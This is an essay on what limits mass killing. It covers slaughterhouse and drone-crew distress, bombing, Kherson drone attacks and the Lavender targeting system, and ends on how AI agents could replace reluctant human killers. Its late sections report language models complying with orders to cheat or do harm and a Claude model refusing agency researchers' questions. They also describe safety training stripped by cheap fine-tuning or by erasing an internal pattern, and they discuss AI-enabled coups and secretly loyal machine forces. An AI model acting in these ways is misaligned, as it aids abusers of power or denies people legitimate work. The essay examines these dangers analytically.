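Slade and Alleyne looked for every study of the psychological effects of slaughterhouse work and found only fourteen that met their criteria. Eight measured mental health, four examined how workers coped, and two dealt with crime in the surrounding area. The workers generally did worse than the comparison groups, but rates of depression ranged from about 10% to 50%. Rates were highest among women in American poultry plants, 48% of whom had depressive symptoms, compared with 20% of other working women in the same area.

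Leibler and colleagues found much less distress. They interviewed 137 volunteers from a Nebraska beef plant with about 2,000 employees, using a short questionnaire about the previous month. Six people (4.4%) had serious psychological distress, compared with 3.6% of the American population, a rate that would have meant about five cases. Another 14.6% had mild or moderate distress, compared with 11.6% nationally. Union leaders recruited the participants, and the most distressed workers may not have volunteered.

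*Is depression a risk factor for meatpacking injuries?*, by Lander, Sorock and colleagues, found that 13.8% of 268 workers at plants in the American Midwest screened positive for depression, about four times the rate in the general public. The researchers had deliberately included injured workers, so their sample was not representative. *Depressive Symptoms Among Pork-Processing Workers in the Midwest* found symptoms in 11.9% of workers. Those who had worked there for more than 35 months were twice as likely to have symptoms as newer workers (16% against 8%). If workers simply got used to the job, the rate should have been lower among those who had been there longer.

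### Killing, injury, pay and insecurity

Torella quotes MacNair as saying that the demand for meat keeps exposing workers to trauma. But slaughterhouse workers have other reasons to be unhappy. The work is cold, noisy and repetitive. Studies that Victor and Barnard cite put the injury rate at 20% to 36% a year, and Slade and Alleyne report that American plants average two amputations a week. Pay is low, and migrants make up about 70% of the workforce in Britain.

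One Danish study in the review tried to separate the effects of slaughter from those of low-status work. Experts rated 44 occupations for dirtiness and prestige, and the researchers chose cleaners and home-care workers as the closest match to slaughterhouse workers. The 58 slaughterhouse workers had slightly lower well-being than people in other occupations, while the cleaners and carers did not. The study could not show whether killing caused the difference, since cleaners and carers don't work with knives on a fast line and many slaughterhouse workers never kill.

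Comparing jobs within a plant should be more informative, because killers and non-killers there have the same employer and similar pay. The results are mixed:

- In Brazil, depression and anxiety were highest among workers in the cutting sector, many of whom probably handled carcasses.
- In an Australian sample of only 26 people, the workers who loaded out the carcasses scored highest for aggression, ahead of those on the kill floor.
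- In Nebraska, only one of the six seriously distressed workers came from the cutting floor, but Leibler and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between distress and work area. Slade and Alleyne's summary says that kill-floor workers were more distressed, which is stronger than the study's own conclusion.

The Nebraska results are also weak evidence against insecure status as the main cause. Four of the 126 Hispanic workers had serious distress, compared with two of the ten non-Hispanic white workers. Ten people are far too few to rely on, and immigrants may have been more reluctant to admit distress.

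Slade and Alleyne conclude that nobody has shown that slaughterhouse work causes poor mental health. People who already have problems, or a criminal record, may end up in these jobs because they have few other options. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow new recruits over several years alongside similar people in other work. One study followed the women in the poultry plants for five years. Depression fell from 46% at the first interview to an average of 32% over the whole period, but some women dropped out, so the fall may mean that women recovered or adapted, or that the most depressed left the study.

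### Crime near slaughterhouses

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* suggested that men who cracked animals' heads all day got into the habit and did the same to their friends and families. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested this idea with data on 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. They adjusted for factors such as poverty, unemployment and migration, and compared slaughterhouse jobs with jobs in five other industries, including steel forging and industrial laundering. An average-sized slaughterhouse, with 175 employees, was associated with an increase of about 3% on a combined scale of arrests. None of the other industries had a significant effect.

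The results for particular crimes are less consistent. From 1994 to 1997, more slaughterhouse jobs were associated with more arrests overall and more arrests for violent crime. Over the full period, both associations reversed, but more jobs were associated with more arrests for rape and other sex offences. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to a change in the official statistics, which began to include hundreds of tiny slaughterhouses in 1998. But by their estimates, 175 slaughterhouse jobs are associated with about 6% more arrests for rape and about 11% fewer reports of it, and it is hard to see why killing animals would increase arrests while reducing reports. County figures also can't show whether slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes.

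*Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) comes closer to a natural experiment. In 2007 Colombia introduced sanitary rules that led more than 400 slaughterhouses to close, so the closures did not depend on local crime. The study reports that assault and theft fell, and stayed lower, in municipalities that lost all their slaughterhouses. The theory that slaughter work makes workers used to violence does not easily explain the fall in theft, and the study also offers economic displacement as a possible explanation.

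Even if slaughter makes some people more violent, this would not limit killing. An organiser of atrocities would have less trouble with men the work had made aggressive than with men it had made ill.

### How output stays high

Victor and Barnard describe high staff turnover in the industry, as do Fitzgerald and colleagues. Turnover seems to vary between plants, as 55% of the workers in the Nebraska sample had been there for at least five years. But a plant needs very few people to do the killing. If Pachirat's plant replaced each of its four killers every six months, the limit that the South African worker suggested, it would need eight people a year, or 1% of its workforce. It could move the previous killers to other jobs.

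Recruitment is also easy. The writer who described "harvesting" had a short interview, and the interviewer finished by asking whether working in that environment would be a problem. The writer said no, and the company made a conditional job offer. It was hiring for six positions, three of them on the kill floor. The men in South Africa mostly felt they had no other way to support their families, so distress did not necessarily make them leave.

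Machines reduce the need for killers further. Large poultry plants commonly use a machine to cut the birds' throats, with a worker standing by for those it misses. That worker may watch thousands of deaths a day but directly cause few of them.

Employers therefore have little commercial reason to deal with workers' distress. *Hazards of the job* (de-Quadros and Oliveira, 2024) examined 26 documents from the health programmes of poultry and pork slaughterhouses in southern Brazil, where the industry's workers take more sick leave for mental disorders than workers in general. Only two slaughterhouses acknowledged in these documents that the work posed any psychological risk.

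### How far the comparison goes

Slaughterhouses most resemble the organised killing of people in their division of labour. Few people did the killing at Pachirat's plant or in the Operation Reinhard camps, so others could replace them, and their distress need not have reduced the number killed.

But slaughterhouses get their cattle from farmers, who breed them, keep them behind fences and send them in by lorry. Cattle cannot hide with neighbours, warn one another or organise a revolt, and no army is coming to free them. In Poland and Rwanda, finding and trapping the victims took far more people than killing them did, and slaughterhouses have no equivalent of this work. Farmers also replace the animals they sell, so the supply of cattle never runs out.

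Slaughter is legal, so companies can advertise the jobs and workers need not fear a trial, but not everyone approves of the work. Some of the South African workers lied about where they worked, and one lost friends who called him a killer. Several Muslim workers found the job easier to accept because they were providing their community with halal meat. A regime can offer its killers similar support through orders and propaganda, but people raised to believe that murder is wrong may not trust these assurances, particularly if the regime looks likely to fall.

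The workers' beliefs about animals matter most in this comparison. Most people who eat meat think it is acceptable to kill a cow for food, so a worker may be upset by the blood or feel pity without believing he has done wrong. Yet some of the South African men felt guilty and expected to answer for the killing after death. If killing troubles people even when law and custom permit it, killing human beings should trouble them more. The fact that slaughterhouses keep running easily is therefore poor evidence that people would get used to murder as quickly.

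Regimes try to remove this difference with propaganda that describes people as animals, but it does not always work, as Kube's objection to shooting German Jews at Minsk showed.

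## Killing from a distance

The men who stun cattle stand within arm's reach of them. Bomber crews and drone operators kill from much farther away, without having to touch their victims or hear them scream. If reluctance depends on closeness, armed forces had found a way to avoid it long before anyone built machines that choose their own targets.

### The bombing of Tokyo

On the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, American B-29 bombers attacked north-eastern Tokyo with incendiary bombs. About 1.1 million people lived in the target area, mostly in closely packed wooden houses, and a strong wind drove the fires together. Sams (2015), in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*, counts 279 bombers over the city in less than three hours. Most estimates of the death toll are between 90,000 and 100,000, though Smithsonian Magazine puts it above 100,000.

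A B-29 normally carried eleven men, so at most about 3,100 airmen flew over Tokyo that night. There were about 30 deaths for each of them, compared with three for each policeman at Józefów, and between 320 and 360 for each bombardier. The bombing lasted two hours and forty minutes, an average of about 34,000 deaths an hour, as many as the Germans shot at Babi Yar in two days. Some victims must have died after the last aircraft left, and the ratio of deaths to airmen leaves out the ground crews, who had worked for 36 hours to get the bombers ready.

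The airmen's objections to the plan, as historians record them, were about their own safety. Their commander, Curtis LeMay, had ordered them to bomb from about 1,500 to 2,100 metres, much lower than usual, and had removed most of their guns. Many thought it safer to fly high and wanted to keep the guns. They also disliked leaving their gunners behind. Some pilots turned back because they were afraid of being killed, and 96 airmen died or went missing.

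A few men may have had moral objections that never reached the records. Britain's Bomber Command could label a man who would not fly as "lacking moral fibre", which in practice meant cowardice and left little room for conscience. The crews over Tokyo knew something of what they were doing. Their orders named small factories as the main target and civilian casualties as a further aim, because casualties would disrupt production at the larger plants. Some airmen in the later waves put on oxygen masks because the smell of burning flesh had entered their aircraft.

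Language, as well as altitude, helped to distance bomber crews from the people they killed. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee quotes Leonard Cheshire, a British bomber pilot who saw Cologne on fire and wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning with it. The Air Ministry had used the same word in February 1942, when it ordered Bomber Command to attack civilian morale. In October 1943 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, urged the ministry to stop denying that the aim was to destroy German cities and their inhabitants. He evidently did not expect that saying so would make his crews unwilling to fly.

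Weather, aircraft and supplies limited the bombing of Japan before the crews' reluctance or fatigue did. LeMay's force had clear skies over Japan on only about seven days a month, and normally only 60% of its bombers were fit to fly. In the nine days after it firebombed Tokyo, it carried out four more fire raids, then stopped because it had used up its incendiaries. Bombing was also useless for killing only one group within a population, because it kills whoever lives in the target area. Himmler could not have used it to murder Jews and spare their neighbours.

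### Illness among drone crews

Crews can fly the US Air Force's missile-armed Predator and Reaper drones from bases in the United States. The pilot releases the weapon, the sensor operator keeps the camera and often a guiding laser on the target, and both watch the weapon hit. Nobody is shooting at them, so if they become ill, the cause cannot be the danger that complicates most studies of veterans.

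Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). Forty-seven (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The usual estimates for military personnel returning from deployment are 10% to 18%, while about 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in any one year. Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week or had been in the post for more than two years were more likely to have symptoms.

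About half of those invited took part in the survey, and the sickest may have declined. An earlier review of Air Force medical records found that doctors had diagnosed and treated PTSD in fewer than 1% of drone operators. The survey's figure of 4.3% may be higher partly because it used a questionnaire instead of a diagnosis, but crews may also hide symptoms from doctors who can ground them.

A later Air Force survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered only people who had been exposed to at least one traumatic event in real time. Of the 715 surveyed, 6.15% met the symptom criteria, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The rate was higher among those who had seen more events in which bystanders died and those who felt they shared responsibility for such a death. Because the survey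 excluded people without traumatic exposure, the figure is not evidence that drone crews were getting sicker.

The largest comparison, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. The operators were younger and had higher aptitude scores, which are both associated with lower risk, but their risk of a diagnosis was still 34% lower after adjustment for these and other differences.

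Nelson and colleagues suggest that the Army may select resilient people as operators, or that operators may play down their symptoms to keep their jobs. Many Army operators also never fire a weapon, since most Army drones are used only for surveillance. Kieffer and Stahlman found that Air Force drone pilots had fewer mental disorders than people in other Air Force occupations between 2003 and 2019, though the rest of the drone crews had more fatigue.

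Fatigue briefly limited the number of drone flights. In June 2015 The New York Times reported that the Air Force would cut its daily flights from 65 to 60 because stress and long hours were driving operators out. That August the Pentagon announced plans for as many as 90 flights a day, with help from the Army and contractors. The military had started planning around the shortage within two months, though training the new crews would have taken much longer.

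### How a screen brings the victim closer

Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, asked more than 100 American crew members who had killed people with drones whether it was like playing a video game, and all of them said it was not. Philosophers and journalists had often made that comparison, claiming that drone operators saw only blips on a screen. Nearly three-quarters of the crew members remembered an emotional response to their first kill. About a third felt negative emotions, and many also felt pride or relief, most often because they had protected American troops on the ground.

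Lee, who interviewed 90 members of the Royal Air Force's Reaper community, thinks the camera explains this. For most of the twentieth century, aircrews moved farther from their victims, physically and psychologically. A British fighter pilot in 1918 might open fire from 100 yards. By the Second World War some bombers flew at 25,000 feet, and by 2003 the air force could launch a cruise missile from more than 500 kilometres away. Reaper crews may sit on another continent, but at full zoom they see about as much as the pilot did at 100 yards. They also keep watching after the strike because they have to assess the damage.

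Drone crews may have watched a target for a long time before a strike. The Intercept (2021) quotes an intelligence analyst who had watched a man behave like "a normal dad" every day for six months and found the strike emotionally difficult. A sensor operator described watching a boy collect the pieces of his father as the worst day at work. Cheshire could not have seen any single person die from his bomber over Cologne.

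Some of the distress does not come from killing anyone. One of Lee's interviewees came back from a school camping trip, and eighteen hours later he was at work watching a man cut off a prisoner's head, unable to intervene. Watching this could cause moral injury, but it would not make anyone refuse to fire, and it might make them more willing to.

Interviews with 74 American crew members cast some doubt on Lee's explanation. Crew members were more likely to react badly if they had seen civilians killed or property destroyed by accident. Familiarity with the target and high-definition video made no measurable difference. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, but the results suggest that killing the wrong person troubles crews more than seeing the intended target clearly. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators,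 analysts* reported that Congress's final draft of the bill would require the Pentagon to measure moral injury among these crews, so better figures may follow.

About 4% of the people Campo interviewed (roughly four people) had tried to avoid killing. Half of them told their superiors, who kept them off missions likely to end in a strike, and the others quietly arranged to be elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because Campo interviewed only people who had killed at least once and so missed anyone who got out before their first strike. Still, 4% is below Browning's estimate of 10% to 20% for the police battalion at Józefów, even though the drone crews were not in hostile country and could go home at night. But the crews' targets were mostly suspected fighters, and people are less likely to refuse to kill fighters than to refuse to shoot children.

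Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described a different kind of resistance. They had been directed to strike, but something about the target or its surroundings bothered them, so they took time to check and then recommended or demanded another course of action. All were convinced that they had prevented civilian casualties. Nobody can verify that, and Campo, an Air Force officer, collected the stories from his own community, but they describe a real safeguard. It depended on the crew having a good view and enough time to use it.

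### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

In Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro River from Russian forces, drone operators' clear view of the people below does not seem to have stopped them from attacking civilians. In May 2025 the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had been attacking civilians there with short-range drones since July 2024. It found that the attacks were widespread and systematic and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The Kyiv Independent reported that the commission attributed them to a coordinated state policy of terrorising the population and driving it out. The commission's evidence included more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews.

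The attacks had killed roughly 150 civilians by then, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*. Brovko and Kovalenko report in the Ukrainian outlet Babel that the drones mainly hit people in the street or in vehicles, and that the operators also attacked ambulances. In September the commission said the pattern extended over 300 kilometres along the river and into neighbouring provinces (United Nations, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). By October it had added the crime of forcible transfer (UN News, 2025). Russia denies targeting civilians.

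The operators steer these drones using a live camera, so they can usually see whether they are chasing a soldier or a woman on a bicycle. The commission's findings do not cover how many operators took part or whether any refused. They may have been a small, self-selected group, since killing about one person every two days does not require many operators. The attacks show that a close view on a screen restrains only operators who care about the person they are looking at, or whose commanders do.

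Kherson also differs from the earlier cases because Russia did not control the territory where the victims lived, and the drone operators needed nobody to gather or guard them. Like the armed bands in Bosnia, the operators could empty a place by killing a small share of its inhabitants and frightening the rest into leaving.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Drone operators at least look at the person they are about to kill. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a process in which officers might barely look at a person before approving them as a target. His article *Lavender*, published in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

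Officers said that Lavender, an artificial intelligence system, rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. After officers checked a sample and found that the system was right about 90% of the time, they could treat its lists almost as orders. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. The air force often bombed the men at home, with their families.

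The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts, a computer system exists and a person signs off on each target, but the accounts differ on how much that person does. The officers were anonymous, and The Guardian's report of their claims, published the same day, relied on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. But six people gave broadly consistent accounts, and only the army has the records that would settle the matter.

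One officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need nearly nine years at half an hour each. If the 90% figure was right, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and an officer who checks only that the voice on a telephone is male will catch very few of them. Campo's twenty-two crew members stopped strikes because they had time to become suspicious.

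The officers' accounts contain little evidence that a machine had to overcome any reluctance. One said that everybody in his unit had lost people in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine did the work coldly, which made it easier. He and his colleagues already wanted to hit Hamas. According to Abraham, they had been short of targets because human analysts took a long time to investigate each name. If the officers are right, Lavender relieved that shortage, and the work felt colder as a side effect.

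### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Volunteers rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine an explicit rule for reporting. Among those who instead set the machine's dial between accuracy and profit, at most about 16% chose full honesty.

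The three figures suggest that vagueness mattered more than the machine. A volunteer who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to admit that he is lying, which he can avoid by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the lie to the machine. Official language about "morale" gave bomber crews and their commanders a similar way to avoid stating what they were doing. When volunteers in further experiments wrote instructions in ordinary words, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

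Cheating at dice differs greatly from killing. The sums were small, the volunteers saw no victim, and most people regard a lie about a die roll as a minor fault. The volunteers also faced no trial and had no comrades to answer to. An effect that is large when the stakes are trivial might shrink or vanish when a person knows that someone will die. Testing this by experiment would be unethical, and the dice results cannot be used to estimate how many more people would order a killing if they could hand it to a machine.

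The experiments also concern the person who gives the instruction. Leaders such as Himmler had no great difficulty doing this, but the men further down were sick or asked for other duties. Another finding is more relevant to those men. When told to cheat as much as possible, many people refused, while the language models usually complied.

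## Autonomous agents in place of human killers

In the dice experiments, many people refused to cheat to the maximum, but language models usually did so when told to. If machines like these could do the work of soldiers and policemen, a ruler would no longer depend on anyone's willingness to kill. Amodei argued in January 2026 that this dependence restrains today's autocracies, since people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Autocracies that used AI instead would not have these limits.

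Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company tries to train into its AI model Claude, makes a similar argument. People who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and Anthropic calls this need "a natural check". Advanced AI could remove the check by doing these people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

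Amodei's version of the argument concerns how cruel each person is prepared to be, while in the constitution's version the check works only "when enough people refuse". History better supports the constitution's version. At Józefów, the policemen who declined to shoot saved nobody, but the regiments that mutinied together in Petrograd helped to bring down the tsar.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, develops the argument furthest. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace all three. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, both far beyond the technology of April 2025.

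In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey their master even when ordered to break the law. A human henchman may inform on his boss or hesitate for fear of prison, but an AI agent does not have that fear. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, and they think governments in particular should not use agents without this safeguard.

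### Killing without fatigue

Replacing human killers with machines that never refuse orders would raise p, the share who take part, to 1 in the formula for killing capacity. Machines also don't need rest, and Forethought assumes that an AI system running day and night works about five times as many hours as a person.

Autonomous agents would have made less difference to the massacres of the 1940s than it seems. If 10% to 20% of men refuse, eliminating refusal gives the organiser only 11% to 25% more killing from the same number of men, and he could get the same increase by assigning more men. The SS also had little trouble replacing men who wore out.

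Machines could make more difference to the work around the killing, which usually took far more people than the killing itself. In Rwanda the killers relied on neighbours who knew which families were Tutsi and where they might hide. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to read and understand the world's electronic communications, and so produce a complete list of people who disagree with a government. Such a list would replace much of what the neighbours knew, though it would not help find someone hiding in a marsh. According to the Israeli officers, Lavender had already eased a shortage of analysts to pick targets.

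Machines would also leave fewer witnesses. Most of what historians know about Józefów comes from men who were there. Forethought similarly argues that secret weapons programmes could do without human workers who might expose them. Machines may record what they did, but their owner can delete the records.

### Repression without defection

A machine has no relatives in the crowd and cannot defect to it. Seeing another machine refuse would not make it more likely to refuse, so k would be close to zero in the model of spreading refusal. Automation would therefore remove the kind of refusal that has damaged regimes the most.

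A ruler would not have to replace his whole army with AI. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Once in power, the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him, who would be the people best placed to overthrow him.

This could happen without anyone planning a coup from the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army that feels threatened by a rival power hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Amodei similarly worries that democracies could have too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

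Everyday repression takes more labour than massacre. Following one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four people's work at 40 hours each, so following ten million people would take 42 million watchers. Amodei imagines a swarm of armed drones that could follow every citizen. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If a drone cost the same to run, following ten million people would cost nearly $1.6 trillion a year at $18 an hour and under $90 billion at $1. Several states spend more than $90 billion a year on their armed forces, but hardly any could afford $1.6 trillion.

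A ruler could still lose control of machine forces if an enemy hacked them or if the people who built them had made them secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought treats both as possible routes to a coup. If the forces all ran on one model, the ruler could lose them all at once, whereas Petrograd's regiments changed sides one after another. Amodei describes AI systems as unpredictable and difficult to control, so a cautious dictator might want to keep some human soldiers.

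### Cruelty that could continue indefinitely

Writers on suffering risks study possible futures with far more suffering than history has seen. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that people with sadistic and psychopathic traits have repeatedly gained power, and that advanced technology could let such a person do far greater and more lasting harm.

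Torturers seem to burn out sooner than members of firing squads, so tireless machines would change torture most. But burnout did not end torture in Greece or Argentina, where it lasted until the juntas fell, or in Algeria, where it lasted until the French left. Torture also ends when the victim dies, and machines would not change that, although some writers on suffering risks worry about artificial minds that could suffer without dying.

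Cruelty could continue indefinitely only if the regime behind it did. Forethought argues that coup leaders might hold power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. On this view, it matters more that autonomous agents would not defect than that they would not tire, because defection is one of the ways regimes end.

The argument gives little reason why a ruler would want endless cruelty. Most regimes that have tortured people did so to get information or to frighten opponents, and one that could read everybody's messages would need fewer confessions. A ruler who enjoyed others' suffering for its own sake would be an exception. Nobody knows how likely such a ruler is, or whether he would get control of the machines. The concern rests on how bad the outcome would be rather than on evidence that it is probable.

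### Machines that might be more restrained

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that autonomous weapons, though imperfect, could behave better than soldiers under the stress of battle. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he reasoned that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. He added that it would not panic or take revenge for a dead comrade. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

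Much of the evidence about human killers supports him. Collins described attackers who go into a frenzy when the other side collapses, and American soldiers in Iraq reported more unethical conduct as their deployments grew longer. The guards on the march from Helmbrechts kept killing against orders, which machines that followed orders would not have done.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack would kill too many bystanders. Human Rights Watch added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions such as compassion restrain soldiers. It warned that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him.

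Sharkey's objection concerns what machines can do, and machines have improved a great deal since he made it, though Anthropic still considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better technology does not address the warning about dictators, because Arkin's governor enforces whatever rules its owner installs, and a regime that wants a massacre would install rules that allow it.

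Obedient machines would thus prevent killings that commanders do not want, but would also carry out the killings they want. Which effect is larger depends on whether soldiers or their commanders cause most atrocities. Arkin's case is strong for an army that tries to obey the laws of war but has trouble controlling frightened or angry soldiers. It is weak for most of the massacres in this history, including those by the Einsatzgruppen, the NKVD, the Rwandan extremists and the Indonesian army, because governments or armies organised them.

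### What machines would still need

A state that replaced its killers with machines would still need factories, electricity, spare parts and access to its victims. Tireless guards would not have raised the toll in places like Treblinka, where the victims within reach ran out before reluctance or fatigue stopped the killers.

Machines may ease some of the other limits on atrocity, though. The German shooting squads could work only behind their own front line, whereas Russian drones kill people in Kherson from across a river. A state using AI might also find people in hiding faster.

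The most advanced systems need computer chips that few countries can make. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing the best ones in quantity. Most other repressive states have no leading AI companies, and North Korea has no significant AI industry. Some governments could seize data centres that foreign companies have built on their territory, which would let them run advanced AI but not improve it.

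The shortage of chips offers limited protection, because hunting people on a street probably does not require the best AI. But the shortage could make it harder for a population to defend itself. In response to the objection that drones can fight drones, Amodei argues that such defences need AI of comparable power. Citizens would not have it, so even a stable balance between rival powers could leave each free to repress its own people.

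### Refusal by training

If people no longer have the chance to refuse, developers could try to train machines to refuse. Anthropic has given Claude a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with the most flagrant attempts to seize power illegitimately. These prohibitions limit only Claude's own actions, so it can always comply with them by refusing. A Rwandan ordered at gunpoint to kill could not refuse as safely. In less flagrant cases, Anthropic wants Claude to judge whether people are gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or the press can check them, and whether they are acting openly.

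O'Keefe's law-following agents would use a clearer standard, which a court or an army could more easily accept. But the people in power often write the laws. Forethought gives the example of an AI system that follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones that later help someone stage a coup. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by telling Claude that it can support checks on power even when the law doesn't require them. The drawback is that a company's idea of legitimate power then shapes what the machine will do.

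Tests of whether models refuse harmful tasks are not reassuring, though most concern ordinary crime. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Maksym Andriushchenko, Alexandra Souly and colleagues, gave AI agents openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment. Several leading models often complied without any trick to get round their training, and a simple standard prompt made others comply too. Newer models have since replaced those, and a request for fraud differs from a government order that cites national security, which might be harder to refuse because it looks legitimate.

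Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also be undone. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that retraining one of OpenAI's commercial models on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed its safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 openly available models from refusing harmful requests by erasing a single pattern in their internal activity. Anyone with a copy of a model can therefore retrain it. Organisers have also tried to change men, as the Greek army did with its conscripts, but that took months of brutality and had to be repeated with each intake.

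Copies of one model also refuse or obey together. Suppose that each of 500 soldiers has a 15% chance of refusing an order and decides independently. About 75 refuse and 425 obey. Now suppose that 500 machines run the same model, and there is a 15% chance that its training makes it refuse orders of that kind. Either all 500 refuse or none do. On average the two forces are equally obedient, but the machines may refuse as a body, which soldiers rarely manage. (In practice copies differ somewhat, because chance and the details of each request affect what a model does.)

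A ruler can deal with such a refusal in private, before any operation begins, by testing the model in simulation and rewording the order. If each new wording has a one in ten chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will work, and a wording that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The machine's refusal can stay inside the laboratory, whereas Trapp's men refused in front of their comrades and the protesters in Tiananmen Square learned of Xu's refusal.

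One advantage of trained refusal is that a model does not get used to killing unless somebody retrains it, whereas killers in Rwanda became less likely to stop as the weeks went on. But a model is not sickened by killing either. Some policemen at Józefów stopped only after they had shot someone, and a machine that accepted its first order would not have that reason to refuse the second.

Anthropic also rules out mutiny. It wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, and not to undermine the people who legitimately oversee it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. The company reasons that Claude often has limited context, may be the target of deception, and could repeat the same error across many conversations. This is a sensible precaution, because a machine army that rebelled whenever it thought its orders were wrong would be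 dangerous too. A model trained this way would behave like General Xu, who declined to lead his troops but passed on the order, rather than like the regiments that mutinied in Petrograd.

The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over such limits began in early 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and other work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance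 of Americans".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department in January to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

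Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said that the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, and that Anthropic's position could put troops at risk. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". In its view, officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

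Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" and that new contract language had made almost no progress on its two concerns, autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

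Law-following AI would not have settled the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic. AI that refused only illegal orders would have met Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use", but Anthropic was refusing some uses that might be legal.

Claude's refusals also came up in court. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved these problems. A model's maker can evidently remove unwanted refusals as well as train them in.

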